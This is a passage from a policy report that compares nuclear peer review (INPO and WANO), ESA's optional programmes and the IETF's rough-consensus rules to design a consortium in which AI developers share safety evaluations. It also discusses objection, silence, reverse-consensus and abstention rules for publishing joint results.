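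The fine proposed that August was the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, and 33 present and former operators faced fines of their own. When the commissioners allowed the plant to restart, the NRC's staff said the company's changes had addressed the "root causes" of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

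### Pressure from peers and from the regulator

INPO's evaluators had identified the weak management more than two years before the shutdown, which is good evidence that peers can diagnose a problem. But the grade did little to solve it. The plant kept running for almost 15 months after INPO gave it the lowest grade, and INPO had raised the grade by the time of the shutdown. Pate's account of INPO's earlier visits contains no mention of anyone sleeping.

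Insurance had no visible effect in those months either. As a condition of its cover, NEIL had asked the company to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report, and the company had agreed in November 1984. NEIL could have read about the problems well before the NRC acted, but Pate mentions no response from NEIL in his letter. Cancellation is such a severe threat that an insurer may find it hard to use against a plant that is still operating legally.

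The NRC's early efforts also failed. In June 1986 it imposed the $200,000 penalty and criticised the operators' complacency, and its senior officials met the company's leaders, but the sleeping continued. The shutdown was different because the company could not sell power from Peach Bottom until the NRC was satisfied.

It is harder to say who brought about the change in leadership. The NRC had kept the plant closed for nine months before Pate's letter, and the company had still held nobody at its head office responsible. Austin resigned 23 days after the letter, so INPO's pressure may well have been decisive. But by then the letter was no longer private, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant. The case is therefore weak evidence that confidential peer pressure works on its own, but better evidence that peers can add to a regulator's pressure, particularly when they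 are willing to tell the regulator what they know.

It is also hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the industry's overall improvement. INPO reported in 2007 that the typical US plant produced 63% of its potential output in the early 1980s and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. INPO attributes this improvement to the industry's commitment to go beyond regulation, which INPO supported. However, the NRC oversaw the same plants throughout, and their owners also earned more when reactors ran without interruption. Every US operator joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it for comparison.

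### WANO before and after Fukushima

WANO has to persuade operators in many countries, under many regulators. Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, a station could expect a WANO review about once every six years. WANO set up a commission that month to draw lessons from the accident, and in October its members voted on the commission's recommendations in Shenzhen, China. The vote was unanimous, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, though this does not mean that WANO's rules required unanimity.

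The recommendations included more frequent reviews, a worldwide strategy for responding to accidents, and reviews of plant design upgrades. Kearney (2011) also reported in *WANO expands scope of activities* that sanctions would apply for non-compliance. Stations would have a review every four years and a follow-up visit halfway between reviews. Over 12 years, each station would have three reviews and three follow-ups instead of the previous two reviews.

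In 2013, Nuclear Engineering International described station reviews as mandatory under both the old and new schedules. It is unclear from these accounts whether a member could in practice have declined a review before 2011, what the sanctions are, or whether WANO has ever used them.

WANO could not start the new schedule immediately because its centres in Moscow, Paris and Tokyo needed more staff. Its members' unanimous agreement also left open how closely it should examine plant design. In 2013 WANO said it needed to be "very thoughtful and selective" about which aspects to evaluate. By 2018, it used general design information in its reviews but did not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). Members had found it easier to agree on the principle than on the details, as had the AI institutes' network with its guidance on evaluations.

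The same article reported that each member was now receiving a review every four years. WANO has announced that it and its members completed all 12 post-Fukushima projects, which covered more than 460 plants. This is WANO's own judgement of its work, and it does not establish how many stations had their reviews on time or how many corrected the faults that reviewers found.

### Whether the results should be public

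The main criticism of both bodies is that confidentiality hides poor performers from the public. In early 1986, people living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing that INPO had just given the plant its lowest grade. Secrecy also makes INPO hard to judge, since outsiders cannot check whether badly graded plants improve.

Defenders reply that candour depends on confidentiality. An evaluator who suspects that a crew is becoming careless may tell the chief executive, but would probably leave it out of a public report. Plant staff may also speak less freely if a lawyer could later quote them, and INPO's members avoid using its documents in lawsuits. The argument is reasonable but hard to test without a comparable set of published reviews. Peach Bottom offers it little support, because confidentiality did not make the company's executives candid with INPO, but this was a single company in crisis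 and so is weak evidence about ordinary evaluations.

Some of INPO's information reaches the regulator. If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require a company to report, it must make sure that someone reports it. It also encourages plants to let the NRC read their evaluations on site. This raises the opposite worry, that the regulator may rely on INPO too much. In 1991 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight.

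The public can at least read the NRC's annual assessments. For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). That identifies the five reactors that most need attention but does not distinguish among the other 90. INPO's grades might distinguish among them, because they measure plants against a standard of excellence. A consortium of AI developers that copied INPO's secrecy would leave the public with less information, because AI developers have no licensing agency to publish separate assessments.

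## Optional programmes at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) is an organisation of European governments that pool money to build satellites, rockets and other spacecraft. A nuclear operator that keeps refusing INPO's evaluations may lose its membership, but ESA's treaty lets member states decline to join an optional programme and remain members. In practice, they use this right by deciding how much to pledge, and a project may be abandoned if the pledges are too small.

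### Mandatory and optional activities

Under Article V of the current text of the ESA Convention (ESA, 2010), every member state takes part in the mandatory activities, which include education, technology research and a scientific programme. Each member also takes part in the optional activities unless it formally declares itself "not interested in participating". Optional programmes can cover satellites, launch sites and rockets.

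| | Mandatory activities | Optional programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Majority of all member states | Majority of all member states |
| Total funding | Unanimous decision every few years | Participants set it out in a joint Declaration |
| Each state's share | Based on national income, up to 25% | The same, unless all participants agree otherwise |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of all member states | Two-thirds of the participants |

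The Convention requires states to agree unanimously on the total they must pay for activities they cannot opt out of. Optional programmes need only a majority, since an outvoted state can stay out.

### From proposal to commitment

Annex III of the Convention describes how an optional programme starts:

1. The chair of ESA's Council, on which every member state has one vote, sends the proposal to all of them.
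2. The Council accepts it by majority. This brings the programme into ESA without obliging any state to pay for it, much as an OECD decision does not bind a member that abstained.
3. A state that doesn't want to take part has three months to declare that it is not interested.
4. The remaining states write a Declaration. It sets out the programme's phases, timetable and expected cost (the "financial envelope"), each state's contribution, and the first binding commitment.
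5. A state that cannot accept the Declaration by its deadline drops out. Other member states may join later on terms agreed with the participants.

A state that stays out of an optional programme has no vote on matters that concern only that programme. Starting a new phase requires the approval of two-thirds of the participating states, and those states must also provide two-thirds of the money. A state that pays more than a third can therefore block a new phase, but the others may arrange to continue without it.

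Participants have less freedom to leave once a phase has begun. They may withdraw over rising costs only if the overrun exceeds 20% of the envelope, not counting general price increases. In a €100 million programme, for example, a state may leave if the cost reaches €125 million but not if it reaches €115 million. A state that leaves must still pay its share of the spending already authorised for the current phase.

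### Pledges in place of declarations

Under the treaty, a state joins an optional programme unless it opts out within three months. In practice, states opt in at ESA's ministerial councils, which take place about every three years according to ESA's *Media backgrounder* (2016). Each government enters the sum it will contribute to each programme in a file called Document 100, and a government that enters nothing pays nothing.

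States also depart from the treaty's income-based shares, sometimes widely. In 2025, Spain pledged the full €325 million for one Earth observation project.

Some projects have a minimum participation threshold, which ESA expresses as a sum of money or a percentage of the envelope. Any state's money counts towards it, so if one state gives less than ESA hoped, others can make up the difference. They did not do so for an asteroid mission in 2016.

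### The Asteroid Impact Mission

The Asteroid Impact Mission (AIM) was ESA's half of a joint experiment with NASA. NASA's spacecraft, DART, would crash into the small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and AIM would observe the crash and help measure how much it changed the moon's orbit. The results would help in planning how to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

ESA's half of the mission would cost around €250 million, according to Astronomy Now's *Future of asteroid deflection mission to be decided soon*, but ESA did not need all of it at once. Its director general, Jan Wörner, wrote on ESA's blog that the mission directly needed only about €100 million, or 1% of the money pledged at the December 2016 council in Lucerne.

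Foust's *AIM misses the funding target, for now* reports Wörner's account of the negotiations. ESA needed about €60 million from Germany, which at first offered €35 million. Other countries, including Luxembourg and Romania, contributed, but the mission was still short of money. Germany then withdrew its offer, which put AIM below its threshold, and Wörner cancelled it. He did not say how high the threshold was or how much the other states had pledged.

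Money was not generally scarce in Lucerne, where ministers pledged €10.3 billion of the roughly €11 billion ESA had requested, according to McAvinia's *European Space Agency Announces Budgetary Commitments* (2016). DLR's *ESA Council meeting at ministerial level in Lucerne* (2016) put Germany's share at about €2 billion, so the €35 million it withdrew was less than 2% of what it spent on other projects.

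Wörner said that Germany withdrew after adding up the cost of all the programmes, and he blamed a wider preference for practical applications and quick returns. He was AIM's leading advocate, so his explanation may leave out weaknesses in the proposal. Marco Fuchs, whose company OHB was the prime contractor, told SpaceNews that some governments had concerns about the mission's reliability, predictability and schedule.

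Germany stopped the Asteroid Impact Mission (AIM) without a veto by withholding its money, because the states that wanted the mission could not or would not make up the difference.

### Hera

AIM's supporters kept working on it. Luxembourg's deputy prime minister said he would raise the matter with a German minister, and OHB and its partners revised the design to address governments' concerns. ESA studied a cheaper version called AIMlight. NASA continued with DART, according to *NASA Presses Ahead With Asteroid Mission Despite ESA Funding Decision*.

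In November 2019, ministers funded a successor called Hera. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at Space19+* (2019) lists what each state pledged.

| | AIM, 2016 | Hera, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's final pledge | None | €60 million |
| Other large pledges | Not published | Italy €30 million, Belgium €22.75 million, Luxembourg €12 million |
| Threshold | Not published | €120 million |
| Total pledged | Below the threshold | €158.35 million |

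Thirteen states pledged money to Hera, together exceeding ESA's target of €140 million. Six others, including the UK, paid into the same Space Safety Programme but pledged nothing specifically to Hera. The pledges covered only 2020 to 2022, so they cannot be compared with AIM's full cost of €250 million.

Germany's pledge matched the sum Wörner had wanted in 2016. ESA's tables do not include Germany's reasons for changing its mind. The redesign, the later schedule and Luxembourg's lobbying may all have helped. Hera was also part of a larger programme with several missions, which gave governments more to bargain over.

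Because of the delay, ESA lost the chance to observe the crash as it happened. AIM would have had to launch in October 2020 to be in place, and Foust had noted that a decision in 2019 would come too late for that. Hera was to examine the damage years later instead.

### Who could have stopped each project

Hera passed its threshold by €38 million, but Germany could have stopped it again by withholding its €60 million, which would have left a total of €98.35 million. The same calculation for other 2019 projects shows how much a threshold's effect depends on the margin by which funding exceeds it.

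| Project | Threshold (€ million) | Pledged (€ million) | States that could each have taken it below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars exploration | 592 | 595.74 | 10 of 14 |
| Lagrange (solar storms) | 85 | 91.44 | UK |
| Hera (asteroid deflection) | 120 | 158.35 | Germany |
| ADRIOS (space debris) | 47.8 | 65.70 | Switzerland |

These figures assume that no other state would have filled the gap. The Mars project in particular was probably safer than it looks, because some states still had unassigned exploration money.

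In the example of the five developers, a threshold keeps D in because D values the project enough. The example predicts that a member that values the project too little will withdraw despite the threshold, as Germany did from AIM. AIM's threshold then prevented the willing states from going ahead with less funding.

### The November 2025 council

At ESA's ministerial council in Bremen in November 2025, states committed much more than ESA had requested to some optional programmes and much less to others. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) gives no overall total, and adding up its tables would mix prices from different years.

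InCubed-3, which supports commercial projects in Earth observation, had a target of €60 million and received pledges of €92.6 million. States had agreed to raise a programme's budget automatically if pledges exceeded it by up to 20%. Pledges for InCubed-3 exceeded the target by 54%, so ESA had to put a separate proposal to the participants in February 2026.

The exploration programme received €2.98 billion of the €3.77 billion it sought, a shortfall of 21%. It had no funding threshold, so it could continue, presumably by cutting or delaying some of its work. It covers many activities in Earth orbit, on the Moon and on Mars, whereas a single spacecraft would not work with a fifth of its parts missing. ESA set thresholds of 60% or 80% of the envelope for some other programmes.

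The participants in Moonlight, a programme for lunar communications and navigation, dropped a proposed new element called ASSIGN. Norway still had to confirm all of its pledged contributions by the end of December, and Belgium had to confirm part of its own by the end of January.

### Contracts in return for contributions

The right to decline explains why a state with no interest in a rocket need not oppose it. To explain why other states pay, we need to look at another of ESA's rules, known as geographical return, under which companies in each state receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the state contributes. ESA measures this with a return coefficient:

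return coefficient = state's share of the value of contracts ÷ state's share of contributions

A state that provides 10% of the money and whose companies win 8% of the contracts has a return coefficient of 0.8. ESA gives more weight in this calculation to contracts of greater technological interest. The ideal coefficient under the Convention is 1, and the Council may not set the minimum below 0.8. If a state looks likely to fall below the minimum, correcting the shortfall takes priority over ESA's usual rules for awarding contracts. ESA also calculates the return for each programme separately, so a government can expect work from the project it funds.

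European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* gives the actual return as 0.9 to 0.95 for all member states over five years. A government that pledges €60 million still has to budget for it, but can tell its parliament that most of the money will pay for jobs at home.

Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* describes attracting investment from member states as the purpose of the system, and doubts that anything could replace the funding it secures. Eurospace represents companies that receive the contracts, so it has an interest in saying so. The pledges themselves are better evidence. In 2025 ESA asked states to support new European rockets through its European Launcher Challenge:

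- France put all of its €179 million into Maia, a French rocket.
- Spain put all of its €169 million into Miura, a Spanish one.
- Germany put 98% of its €363 million into two German rockets, RFA One and Spectrum.

The programme's design may partly explain this pattern. According to European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*, ESA was considering letting companies form teams freely and then adjusting the states' contributions to match the results. Either way, governments were willing to pay a great deal for work their own companies would do.

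The Asteroid Impact Mission (AIM) is the main evidence against overstating how much ESA's geographic return rule encourages states to fund optional programmes. Germany declined to fund AIM even though a German company, OHB of Bremen, led the mission. Germany could expect contracts from whatever ESA programmes it funded, so the rule gave it a reason to spend money through ESA but not necessarily on AIM.

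European Spaceflight notes that the rule can also make programmes more complex and expensive, and Eurospace complains of fragmentation and the heavy controls needed to run the system.

According to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, ESA and its predecessors have applied some form of fair return from the outset, so members have never had an opt-out without also having contracts to gain. Most likely, states contribute much of the money because of the contracts, and the opt-out mainly keeps states that don't want a project from obstructing it. A consortium that copied only the opt-out would probably not reach ESA's level of participation.

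### Money and access to models

ESA's thresholds work because money is divisible and interchangeable. Hera needed €120 million, and a euro from Italy counted the same as one from Germany. An evaluation consortium could fund computing power, translation, test environments or clearing-house staff the same way. Each member could pledge what it liked, and work would begin once pledges reached the threshold.

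If one of six developers withholds its model from a joint red-teaming project, the other five cannot replace it by sending more engineers, the way they could cover a missing payment. They can still test five models, but they could not use a funding threshold to judge whether they had the models they needed. Partial access to a model may also be much less useful than a proportional share of full access. Anthropic had this problem when it tested OpenAI's models without seeing their private reasoning.

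Contract return is hard to copy for a similar reason. ESA can give 10% of the work to a state that pays 10% of the cost, but a consortium cannot divide a warning about a jailbreak among developers according to what each paid. It could pay members' staff to do the testing, but outsiders would then have more reason to doubt the results. Government institutes have something closer to ESA's arrangement, since those that helped with the international network's joint tests often had models tested in their own languages.

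The voting rule would be easier to adopt. A consortium could let only a project's participants decide how to run it, so a developer that had declined to share its model could not weaken the tests for everyone else.

ESA's limits on withdrawal would also address a problem AI evaluators have already faced, in which a developer agrees to a project and then narrows what it supplies. Consortium members could commit to one phase at a time and leave early only if the work grew beyond a stated limit. However, ESA's members accepted such limits in a treaty, and its Council can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. AI developers would have to write the commitment into a contract, and they have so far been reluctant to promise access in advance.

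## Consensus in Internet standards committees

A company that dislikes an Internet standard cannot stay out of it as easily as a government can stay out of an ESA programme, because the company's products still have to work with everyone else's. It therefore has good reason to stay on the committee and argue, so the committee needs a way to decide when the argument is over.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the Internet runs on. It has no formal members. Anyone may join its committees, called working groups, and people take part as individuals rather than for their employers. Since nobody could say who is entitled to vote, working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by voting.

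### What counts as rough consensus

*IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998), known as RFC 2418, sets out the official rule. The dominant view of the group should prevail, but the chair may not measure dominance by how many messages people send or how long they persist. Support from 51% of the group is too little and 99% is more than enough, and the chair decides whether anything in between is sufficient.

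Resnick (2014) explains the principle in a non-binding document, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282). Resnick rejects percentages as a measure of consensus. He wants chairs to look for objections and ask whether the group has addressed each one, which means that it has understood the problem and either changed the proposal or given a good reason not to. The group need not accommodate the objector. For example, if someone objects that a proposed protocol is clumsier than an alternative, the others may agree but still prefer the proposed one because they already have working code for something similar. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy.

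This differs from a rule under which any sustained objection blocks a decision:

| Situation | Any sustained objection blocks | Rough consensus, according to Resnick |
|---|---|---|
| The group answers an objection, but the objector persists | Fails | Can pass |
| Five people raise a technical flaw, 100 approve the proposal, and nobody answers the five | Fails if they persist | Fails |
| Someone raises a serious flaw, gets no answer and gives up | Passes | Fails until the group deals with the flaw |
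| An objector recruits 100 colleagues to repeat a point the group has answered | Fails | Can pass |

Rough consensus is easier to reach when an objector is stubborn than when the objector is merely tired. It also depends heavily on the chair, who must judge whether the group's answer is technically good enough.

### Appeals against the chair

An objector who thinks the chair is wrong can appeal. *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector*, an article by btw.media, describes two grounds: that the group did not adequately consider the objector's views, or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger the work. The dispute goes first to the chair and then to the area director, who manages a field such as security. After that it can go to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The IAB requires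 objectors to appeal within two months of a decision becoming public, and makes the final decision on whether the IETF followed its procedures.

In October 2025 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein escalated a dispute over the adoption of a draft to the IAB. Bernstein (2025) wrote that the area directors had mishandled his first complaint, and that the IESG had called it invalid for copyright-related reasons. He also argued that US antitrust law requires standards bodies to offer an appeals process. This is one party's account, but it shows that a dispute may continue after a chair declares consensus.

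Some IETF participants want to make appeals harder. *Requiring Support for Appeals* (July 2026) proposes that the full IESG or the IAB consider an appeal only if three active participants support it. Objectors could still appeal to the chair and the area director without supporters. The change would discourage abuse by individuals, but it could stop a lone objector who is right.

The IETF is also rewriting Bradner's guidelines. According to slides from its November 2025 meeting, the editors found the percentages confusing and replaced them with a reference to Resnick's explanation. The August 2026 version (Salz, 2026) was still a draft. Nottingham and Resnick (2026) point out in *Making Decisions in the IETF* that the organization's main process document does not explicitly define how a group achieves consensus, more than 30 years after the IETF adopted the slogan "rough consensus and running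 code".

### How Simcoe measured the delay

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Boston University economist Timothy Simcoe links a slowdown in agreement on IETF standards between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would profit from them. His 2010 manuscript of the paper describes the data and estimates in detail.

During those years, working groups received 3,521 drafts. Simcoe analysed the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once, from 249 working groups:

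| What became of the draft | Number | Average time from first to last version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed standard | 1,053 | 774 days |
| Published without endorsement as a standard | 553 | 595 days |
| Expired | 933 | 487 days |
| Unfinished when the data ended | 62 | Not given |

The IETF publishes documents without endorsing them as standards when they contain background information, or ideas that are too new or controversial. These documents and standards both need the working group's rough consensus, so Simcoe was comparing documents approved under the same rule. But companies have much less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow.

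Simcoe measured commercial interest in each group using the email addresses on its mailing list in the year before a draft arrived. He called the percentage of organisations' domains that ended in .com or .net the "suit-share", as opposed to the share of academic "beards". The suit-share averaged 73%.

A simple comparison of groups would have been misleading. Companies may be drawn to technology that is also difficult to design, in which case standards would take longer even if nobody fought over them. Simcoe therefore asked whether a higher suit-share delayed standards *more than* it delayed the other documents. Technical difficulty, a slow chair or a backlog of reviews should affect both kinds, whereas a fight over endorsement should affect only standards. His main equation is

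T = αI + βD + τ(D × I) + controls + error

where T is the time to agreement in days, D is the suit-share, and I is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other document. β is the change in T for each point of suit-share when companies have little to fight over, and τ is the additional change for standards. The controls include the year, the field of technology and the length of the draft.

Simcoe estimated that each percentage-point rise in private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time taken to produce a typical standard. Participation rose by about 30 percentage points during the period, so commercialisation added about 234 days, or eight months.

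In the same estimate, with 30 more points of suit-share, standards took 135 days longer and other documents took 99 days less (β = −3.3 days per point). The eight-month figure is the gap between the two. A little over half of it is extra time that standards took, and the rest counts as delay only if standards would otherwise have become quicker too. When Simcoe analysed standards alone, he found a delay of 4.2 days per point, or about four months for 30 points.

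He also found a delay with his other methods. It was 5.4 days per point when he compared documents within the same working group, and 12.3 days per point when he allowed for documents changing from one kind to the other. Over 30 points, the delay comes to between five months and a year.

The delay was longest for applications and other technology near the user, which was changing fastest. In the main estimate, standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer, relative to other documents, than those with only commercial authors. Simcoe suggests that academics have less to offer a company in return for its support. This fits his theory, in which disputes last too long only if members both want different outcomes and find concessions hard to make. But when he compared documents within the same group, this extra delay shrank to three months and was no longer statistically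 significant.

### Where the comparison may fail

Simcoe assumes that standards and other documents go through the same process. But according to Bradner, the IESG usually gives minimal review to documents that are not meant as standards and reviews standards more thoroughly. A constant difference in review would not affect the result, because α accounts for it. However, if reviewers take extra care over commercially important standards, Simcoe would count some of that care as conflict.

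Authors whose proposal meets fierce resistance may also settle for publishing it without endorsement, and its long delay is then wrongly counted in the group of unendorsed documents. One document went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as information only. To correct for such switches, Simcoe used words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version of each draft to predict its authors' original intent. This method gave the figure of 12.3 days, so the switches may have made his main estimate too low, although the corrected figure is much less precise.

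A .com address is also only a rough sign that someone has money at stake. Simcoe tried a more direct measure, the patents held by the authors' employers, and found no statistically significant difference between standards and other documents. He considers this measure noisy, because few of a company's patents relate to any one standard. Even so, the result weakens the case that fights over licensing caused the delay.

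Every group in the study used rough consensus, so Simcoe measured how much commercial conflict delayed standards under that rule, not how much time the IETF would save by voting. Some of the delay may also have been worthwhile. In earlier drafts of the paper, he found that standards that took longer received more citations. Longer arguments may have produced better standards, or people may have argued longest about the most important ones.

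### Consensus as a war of attrition

A second paper, *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012), explains how delay could improve the result. It treats consensus as a war of attrition, in which the side willing to wait longest wins. Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 working paper gives the mathematics.

Two companies each propose a standard, and each knows only how good its own proposal is. They cannot compromise or pay each other. Both would rather have either standard than none, but the company whose proposal wins gains more. The dispute ends when one of them gives up.

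The company with the better proposal holds out longer. If a company gives up, its gain depends on the quality of its rival's proposal, but if it holds out and wins, its gain depends on its own. A company with a weak proposal therefore gives up first, and the better standard wins. A company whose proposal has quality q gives up at time

t(q) = (v / r) × [log μ − log K(q)]

Here v measures vested interest as the winner's extra gain divided by the loser's gain. The loss from delay per year is r, and μ is the average quality of proposals. K(q) is the part of μ contributed by proposals at least as good as q, so it falls as q rises.

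Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the winner gains 1.5 times as much as the loser (v = 0.5), and the standard loses 10% of its value with each year of delay. A company with a proposal of quality 0.4 gives up after about ten months, and one with a proposal of quality 0.8 after about five years. If these two compete, ten months is a reasonable delay for getting the much better standard. If the proposals are 0.8 and 0.9, the companies argue for five years over a small difference in quality. By then the standard has lost 40% of its value, and both companies would have expected to gain more from tossing a coin at the start.

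Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral party that knows nothing about the proposals' quality. It lets the companies argue for a while, by which time a company with a weak proposal will have withdrawn. If both companies remain, it picks one of the two proposals at random. In the example, the best time to step in is after about 17 months, or about ten months if the winner gains three times as much as the loser.

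The table shows the average quality of the chosen standard in the example, minus a penalty for delay. Choosing the better proposal immediately would score 0.67.

| Winner's gain relative to the loser's | Companies argue until one gives up | Coin toss at the start | Neutral party ends the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 times | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The neutral party hardly improves on letting the companies argue when vested interest is moderate. When vested interest is strong, arguing is worse than tossing a coin at once, and the neutral party helps much more. Reducing the winner's advantage, for instance by limiting what it may charge for patents, would also shorten the argument.

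Farrell and Simcoe suggest giving neutral participants a vote that can break a deadlock. They do not recommend formal coin tosses, which could encourage companies to submit weak proposals. According to Resnick, IETF working groups have tossed coins, but only to decide which proposal to discuss first. A chair who can set aside an objection once it has been answered is closer to Farrell and Simcoe's neutral participants, although the chair has to give a technical reason.

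The model's most doubtful assumption is that companies hold out only because their proposals are good. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often more eager than large ones to have a standard, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' proposals regardless of quality.

### What this means for evaluation standards

AI developers could have similar reasons to fight over a common test. In 2025, a test setup built for Claude caused errors in OpenAI's models. If a consortium had adopted that setup as its standard, Claude might have scored better than it deserved. OpenAI would have had good grounds to object, and Anthropic would have had a reason to resist changing the standard.

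Rough consensus would suit a dispute like this, because the members can investigate it. They could run the test again with different software and see whether the scores change. If the scores stay the same, the chair can reasonably say that the group has answered the objection. A chair's technical judgement would help less with matters of preference, such as the report templates that the government institutes left flexible.

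Developers may also have less need to agree on a single test. Two devices cannot communicate unless they use the same protocol, but a consortium can run two tests on every model and publish both scores. This costs more and makes comparisons harder, but each developer has less to lose. Resnick warns against a bargain in which two sides drop their objections and put both proposals into the standard, because the group then has two unsolved problems instead of one. Two biased tests would have the same defect, unless readers could see how each test favoured its designer's model.

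Farrell and Simcoe's model fits evaluation less well if a developer would prefer no test at all. A developer that expects a poor score on any reasonable test gains from every month of delay. It could hold out indefinitely, and its persistence would not be evidence of its proposal's quality.

A test of a particular danger could be out of date before the developers agreed on it. The average IETF standard took more than two years, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the few months between Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's older models and the published report. In the model, companies that lose more from delay give up sooner, so urgency would shorten the delay somewhat. That works only if both sides are in a hurry, and a developer that would rather have no test would not be.

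Simcoe's estimate of eight months is a poor forecast for an AI consortium because it is based on open committees that included many academics and worked on technology companies needed to share. In a consortium of six developers, every member would have a commercial interest, and the chair might work for one of the developers.

Overruling an objector would achieve less in a consortium that shares AI safety evaluations than it does at the IETF. Companies often adopt IETF standards they argued against because their products must work with everyone else's, but a developer can still sell its model without running a test it opposed.

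## Design options for participation, objection and publication

A consortium cannot force an outvoted developer to supply its model. Besides voting rules, its founding agreement must therefore set out what counts as an objection, when a member may stay out, what a member gains by taking part, and what happens to results that a member dislikes.

### Objections and reasons

Under the simplest rule, any sustained objection stops a decision. This keeps the group from approving work that a member will refuse to do, but it also lets one member block the rest without explaining why.

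Requiring members to give written reasons can discourage them from objecting out of self-interest. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) requires a government that objects to a report on a trade dispute to circulate its reasons at least ten days before the meeting that considers the report. If a developer wrote that a proposed test counts harmless refusals as failures, the other members could check the claim. The developer would be less willing to write that it expects a low score. However, a company with good lawyers can usually find a respectable reason, so the rule does not reliably prevent weak objections.

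MLCommons, an industry consortium, combines written objections with a vote. It runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies submit results for their own systems, and their competitors review them. Under a version of the rules from around the v4.0 training round, reviewers file objections in the first week after submission, and the company responds the following Monday. The review committee seeks "grudging consensus". If it can't reach one, the submitting companies vote, with one vote each. Officials whose organisations submitted nothing break ties. If none of them will vote, a random number generator is used. This is a real counterpart to Farrell and Simcoe's coin toss, though it settles disputes about individual results rather than choosing a standard.

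MLPerf also lets companies vote on objections to their own results, on the assumption that competing interests will balance out. With six submitters, an objection needs votes from four of the other five to win outright. If the accused company could not vote, three would be enough.

### The silence procedure

The military alliance NATO takes no votes and says it has made decisions only by consensus since 1949, at every committee level (NATO, 2023). It can reach consensus through the silence procedure, in which an official circulates a draft that passes unless a government objects by a deadline.

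If decisions pass unless a member objects, a member can tolerate a decision without endorsing it. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* gives the example of Greece, which was uncomfortable with going to war over Kosovo but did not have to vote for it and chose not to object. *NATO decision-making* (2024), from the Swedish defence research agency FOI, credits this procedure with keeping consensus workable when allies disagree. A developer might similarly let its competitors compare their models without having to support the comparison.

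NATO governments consult one another regularly and often know each other's positions in advance, so their silence is usually deliberate. A consortium of developers could guard against accidental silence by requiring every member to confirm receipt of the proposal and at least two members to support it in writing.

The procedure also leaves the veto in place, and the veto becomes more of a problem as a group grows. The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s decision process has an Achilles’ heel* notes that NATO has expanded from 12 members to 32. If each member had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass 89% of the time with six members, 78% with 12 and 52% with 32. Real governments influence one another, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

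### Reverse consensus

Under reverse consensus, a decision passes unless every member present agrees to stop it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses this rule when a panel of independent experts has reported on a dispute between governments. The members must adopt the report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party to the dispute appeals or all the members present agree to reject it. Adoption is almost automatic, because the winning government would have to agree to reject a report in its favor. Under the WTO's predecessor, GATT, the losing government could block a report by itself.

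According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the rule's other uses include setting up a panel and authorising trade retaliation. Most other decisions in the dispute system need ordinary consensus.

Suppose six developers have to decide whether to publish a joint report in which developer F did badly:

| Positions on the report | Ordinary consensus | Reverse consensus |
|---|---|---|
| F objects, the other five want to publish | Withheld | Published |
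| A wants to publish, the other five object | Withheld | Published |
| All six object | Withheld | Withheld |

The first row shows the benefit of reverse consensus. The second shows a drawback, which is that Developer A could insist on publishing a report that the other five consider wrong, or one that contains working attacks. The group would need to correct errors and remove dangerous details before this stage.

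The WTO's experience also shows how a losing party can get around reverse consensus. Governments may appeal a panel's legal findings to the Appellate Body, which can uphold, modify or reverse them, and the panel's report has to wait until the appeal is over (Murrill, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*). But members appoint the appeal judges by *ordinary* consensus, so one government can block appointments. The United States did so, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had fewer than the three judges it needs to hear a case. A losing government could then stop a report by filing an appeal that could not be heard. A consortium that used reverse consensus for publication but ordinary consensus to appoint its editor would have the same weakness.

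Reverse consensus may also lead a developer to refuse to supply its model, because it knows it could not stop publication later.

### Abstaining without blocking

The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) normally requires all member countries to agree to a decision. A country that dislikes a decision but does not need to stop it can abstain, which neither blocks the decision nor obliges that country to follow it.

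*The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003) reports that OECD members that disagree usually abstain instead of voting no. It also describes binding decisions as rare, so members have had few chances to abstain where it matters most. Members still have a veto, and the system depends on their choosing not to use it.

A consortium could write this habit into its rules by accepting an objection only if it identifies a harm that the objector could not avoid by abstaining. A developer could then object if a project would publish an attack that also works on its own model, but it could not stop five others from comparing their models merely because it dislikes comparisons.

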